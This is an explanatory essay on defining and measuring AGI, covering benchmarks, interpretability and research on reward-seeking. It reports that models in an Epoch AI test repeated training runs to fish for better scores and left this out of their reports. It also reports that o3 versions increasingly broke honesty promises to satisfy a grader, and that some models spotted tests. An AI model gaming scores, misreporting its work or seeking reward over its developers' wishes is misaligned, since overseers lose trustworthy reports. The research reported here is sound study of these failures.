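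Other harnesses give the model more help. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against earlier play, and use it to plan. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which slightly inflates the 99 per cent score. They also used the public games, which are easier. The Foundation found that one handmade harness raised a model's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at zero in another.

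The Foundation sensibly wants to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who designed the harness. But the standard harness is also a design choice. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning between moves seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions.

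Bennett prefers to start from Wang's idea of adaptation with limited resources and to treat the software, body and environment as one system. One system is then more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and at least one more. This avoids the arbitrary weights, but it often can't rank two systems. In the toy case, if completing a task means earning at least half the reward, the specialist completes only the first task and the all-rounder completes only the other two, so neither is more adaptable than the other.

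He also rejects simplicity as the best guide to learning. He proposes that a system choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still meeting its requirements. He reports that this improved generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest hypothesis in experiments with binary arithmetic. The result is promising, but binary arithmetic is far simpler than a real-world task such as running a hotel.

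### Why measure at all?

Legg and Veness argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build general machines would "lack reliable techniques for measuring progress". The AGI movement's difficulty in choosing among its own designs supports their argument. However elegant a machine's design, the claim that it learns in a general way is doubtful if it fails a new game that most people can learn in 20 minutes.

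Bennett's objection does more to change what a score describes than to weaken the case for scoring. A lap time depends on the car, the driver and the track together, but a racing team can still learn about the car by changing the engine and keeping the same driver and track. Similarly, researchers can test one model with several harnesses, or several models with one harness, provided they report the whole combination.

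Researchers can also use the scores to decide what to examine next. In May 2026, when the best models still scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 recorded games and identified three kinds of reasoning error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. When GPT-6 Astra did much better in September, the Foundation examined how it played and found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

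If carrying this work from one move to the next helps the model, taking away some of its memory should lower its score. The two harnesses provide a rough test. At the same level of reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6 per cent with the harness that preserved its reasoning and 62.7 per cent with the one that let it keep only its own notes.

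## Large language models, 2022 to 2026

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given "The hotel pool closes at", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made these models famous, in November 2022.

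Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program called a grader scores its answers. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the ability of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, comes from this training.

Companies built language models largely by pursuing higher benchmark scores, rather than by designing the parts of a mind and fitting them together. Yet one trained network can translate, write software and prove theorems, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Language models, a product of the problem-solving framing, therefore came closer than Soar or NARS to the general system that Newell and Wang had wanted.

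### Proofs and exams

In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a version of the proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge published on 20 November. This version also covers a more general form of the hypothesis and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The paper also cites OpenAI's September announcement of computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions.

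Proving a theorem in Lean is as well defined as a problem can be, since Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how its author found it. The Logic Theorist had proved theorems that were already in a book, but nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store, so a list of prepared answers like Block's could not have produced one. People chose the problem and may have guided the work, but the result is strong evidence that these machines can work out answers nobody has given them.

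Exam results improved almost as much. Academics wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which require graduate-level expertise in many subjects. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), OpenAI's o1 scored 8 per cent and GPT-4o scored 2.7 per cent when the exam came out in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent using tools.

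The early scores made the models look worse than they were, because the organisers had tested each question on leading models and rejected it if one of them answered correctly. Fable 5.2 also had tools that the first models did not. But the selection of questions and the added tools explain only part of the rise from 8 to 74 per cent, on questions that most professors could not answer unless they fell within their own subject.

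These results are strong evidence against the idea that people had to develop a science of thinking before they could build a machine with general ability. John Pierce made much the same mistake about speech recognition in 1969. The results leave open the more modest claim that people need such a science to explain how a general machine works and to predict what it will do in untested situations, since a proof or an exam score is little help with either.

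### Sixteen right answers in a row

A model with a high average score can still be quite unreliable. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The four questions in each of the 136 families require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, these five models' average score fell to 85.8 per cent.

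To calculate this, they ran each question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random were all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from c. A model that gets five out of six right is correct 83 per cent of the time on a single try, but its chance of four right answers is only 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family.

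This rule magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families. If every answer had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on a few questions, and different models often failed the same ones. In one family, 15 of the 18 models gave 78 wrong answers between them to the same question, while all 18 gave only 11 to the other three.

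Four people answered one question from each family without calculators and got 90.8 per cent right, a lower score than the best models achieved on a single try. They did not repeat the questions or try the variations, so there is no human figure to compare with 85.8 per cent. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the exam can't show how often models fail on ordinary requests.

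The pattern of mistakes is more informative about the models than the total. People did worst on mathematics, logic and language and best on pictures, while the models did the reverse. About 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects.

Extra reasoning did little to prevent errors on vision tasks. When Kelly and colleagues changed the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its family score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, but its score on vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent. The likely reason, inferred from these scores, is that a model that has misread a picture gains little by thinking about it for longer. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, warns that failures reveal gaps in ability without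 establishing their causes.

In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar version of the question. It might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the question changed the riddle's key condition, or it might accept a false premise. A pupil who has memorised last year's answers makes the same sort of mistake. These errors show why a test of understanding has to include questions that only look familiar.

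### Could a model have invented this?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could do original research. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access. Each had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

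Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent after adjusting for the slowdown, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, the models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its working, Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a network saved during training). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

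Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the human invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, though its output did not mention this. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several bad results. These attempts suggest that the difficulty lay in carrying out an idea as well as in having one.

The test used only one invention, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it is better evidence that a score alone can mislead. A researcher who saw only Fable 5's reported result would have thought its method worked, and Epoch AI had to read the records of what the model did to find out otherwise.

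Epoch AI also tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Earlier that year, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. GPT-6 Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that this weakness varies with the model and the game.

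### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research studies the inside of a neural network to explain how it produces its output. In March 2025, Anthropic published an overview of such research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. The company's researchers had developed a way to break the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku into recognisable pieces, trace how each piece influenced others, and switch pieces off to see what changed.

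When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, written down the 5 and carried the 1, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum.

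That explanation would have satisfied Turing's oral examiner. It describes a correct way to add, and the model could answer further questions about it, but the model had found the answer differently. The result also shows why researchers should be careful with a machine's version of the thinking-aloud protocols that Newell and Simon collected. People can also misreport how they reached an answer, but researchers can check a neural network's explanation against its internal computation.

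Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represented numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The models seemed to add by combining rotations, as on a clock. For example, on a dial numbered 0 to 9, moving nine steps on from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 15. The dial alone can't distinguish 5 from 15 or 95, but the helix also has height, which can represent a number's size.

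Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that works on similar circular patterns. The model used it both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This shared mechanism is the kind of fact about organisation that matters under the thinking-system framing. The scores from a test with a hundred sums and a hundred questions about months would not show that the model answers both in the same way.

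These studies explain small parts of a model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that its method captured only a fraction of what the model computed, even for short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### What single neurons do

Researchers could explain larger parts of a model if its components were easier to understand. A neuron in an artificial network calculates one number from the numbers it receives. For several years, most researchers believed that individual neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated concepts, because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. They therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

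In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to develop the standard view, argued that it was mostly wrong. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises the evidence. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90 per cent had one main function, while only 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. He also forced layers of a network to work with very few neurons. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when space is short, this should have produced more mixtures, but the neurons remained understandable. The additional networks mostly found copies of existing neurons.

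Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) separately reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. The two results support each other, but deciding whether a neuron has "one main function" takes judgement. A neuron that responds to dogs, wolves and fur coats could be said to represent one idea or three. The most optimistic conclusion is that understandable neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which Africa calls highly speculative. Even a complete list of what every neuron does would not explain how they work together.

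Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models at a higher level. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its behavior, and training can strengthen or weaken that influence. Betley argues that good science often depends on having suitable concepts first. Cody gives a similar reason for proposing a general theory of learning systems, but Betley wants the concepts to match how training changes a model.

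### Studies of reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can produce a model that does the right thing for an unexpected reason. A reward-seeking model does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' wishes, and the two get identical scores.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what it believes a grader rewards or what it believes its developers prefer. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The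 researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared how the copies behaved.

The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the instructions, but when they tried this, some capable models recognised it as a test and behaved accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that included no safety training. One task made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.

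| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They also ran 14 coding tests in which the documents conflicted on style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly chose the grader's style over that of users or developers. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, its choices changed much less. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

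Another experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The documents about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86.

The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this version of o3 more sensitive to its grader. It does not show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave, since that model had safety training. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The attempt was a training-course project and used a different model, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume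 that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

Researchers have also begun to study why such traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it describes how a trait becomes more or less common. In its simplest form,

change in trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is how much of the trait an answer shows, w is how strongly training reinforces the answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to rise together.

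Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and 40 of them include remarks about the grader. Thirty of those 40 are correct, compared with 30 of the other 60. If training reinforces all the correct answers equally and no others, the share with such remarks will rise from 40 per cent to 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. The equation gives the same rise of 10 points: the covariance, 0.06, divided by the average w, 0.6. The remarks become more common even though they don't affect the grade, because they happen to appear more often in correct answers.

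*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this first on a simple simulated learner. The reward stayed the same, and only the trait's starting frequency and its correlation with good answers changed. Traits spread when they were correlated with good answers and declined when they were correlated with bad ones, as the equation predicts. The next experiments used small language models.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more detailed framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They divide the change in a trait into separate, measurable training pressures, and they tested the framework on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. Adding variety to remove narrow habits may therefore encourage these broader strategies.

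These studies fit the thinking-system framing because they concern how a system changes, but they rely on measured behaviour. Højmark and colleagues studied the system by changing one thing about it and giving it the same problem again. The framings conflict less here than they did in the argument between AGI researchers and benchmark builders.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used puzzles to test whether reasoning models really reason. They gave models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, which GPS could solve, and gradually made the puzzles larger. They chose puzzles so that they could check every move as well as the final answer.

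Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without writing out long working. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both failed completely on large puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

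A reply appeared within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen, with Anthropic's Claude Opus named as co-author, made two main objections:

- The models had to write out every move, and the largest puzzles needed more text than they could produce. When asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded.
- Some puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can do it, yet the Apple team counted these cases as failures.

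Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. The second objection is still correct and serious, because marking a model wrong on an impossible puzzle doesn't measure its ability to solve puzzles.

The first objection is only partly right. A solution for 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move far exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens. But models already had trouble with eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because it appears in many textbooks.

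Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the tests included only solvable cases. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had difficulty at around eight disks, even when they could work through the moves a few at a time. So the output limit did not explain all the failures.

A person might also fail to write out 255 moves without a mistake, and few would conclude that the person could not think. Shojaee and colleagues were right to examine the steps as well as the answers, but their conclusion went well beyond the evidence. The mistakes also came from 2025 models. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was solving 98.3 per cent of the mathematical and symbolic families in Humanity's First Exam in all 16 attempts, although those tasks are much shorter than a large Tower of Hanoi.

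### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist who believe that general intelligence has already arrived. The article began with Turing's imitation game. In a 2025 test, judges who chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the model for the person 73 per cent of the time, far more than the roughly 30 per cent that Turing had predicted. However, Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that the model had been told to play a particular character, and that without those instructions judges took it for the person only 36 per cent of the time.

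Chen and colleagues did not rest their case on one test. As Johnson explains in a University of California article, they described three levels of evidence:

- At the Turing-test level, a machine can read and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads and solves doctoral problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

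They held that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third because hardly any people reach it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later strengthens their case because it is at least a candidate for the third level.

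This argument belongs to the problem-solving framing, because each level is a list of things a machine can do. Chen and colleagues defend it by noting that we judge other people's intelligence the same way. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because we can usually assume that another person learns and remembers much as we do, so we rarely need to check. A machine may answer like a person but work quite differently, as the addition study shows. Chen and colleagues could reply that a different way of working is not a lesser one. Block would agree, since he wouldn't deny intelligence to his Martians.

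Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, they compared language models to ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and had little memory, but it was already a general-purpose computer because people could program it for any kind of calculation. With this comparison, they emphasized the machine's generality and treated poor performance as something later versions could fix.

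Hong's finding that six leading models fell short of an employee's standard is evidence against the existence of AGI, but it also measures performance. Someone who accepts Nilsson's employment test could therefore use the problem-solving framing to deny that AGI exists. They would then disagree with Chen and colleagues about which problems count and how reliably a machine has to solve them.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the answer. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the terms meant the same thing. This matters because evidence that satisfies one definition of AGI may be irrelevant to another. Someone who shares Wang's view could accept every test result in the *Nature* article and still ask whether a model continues to learn after training ends.
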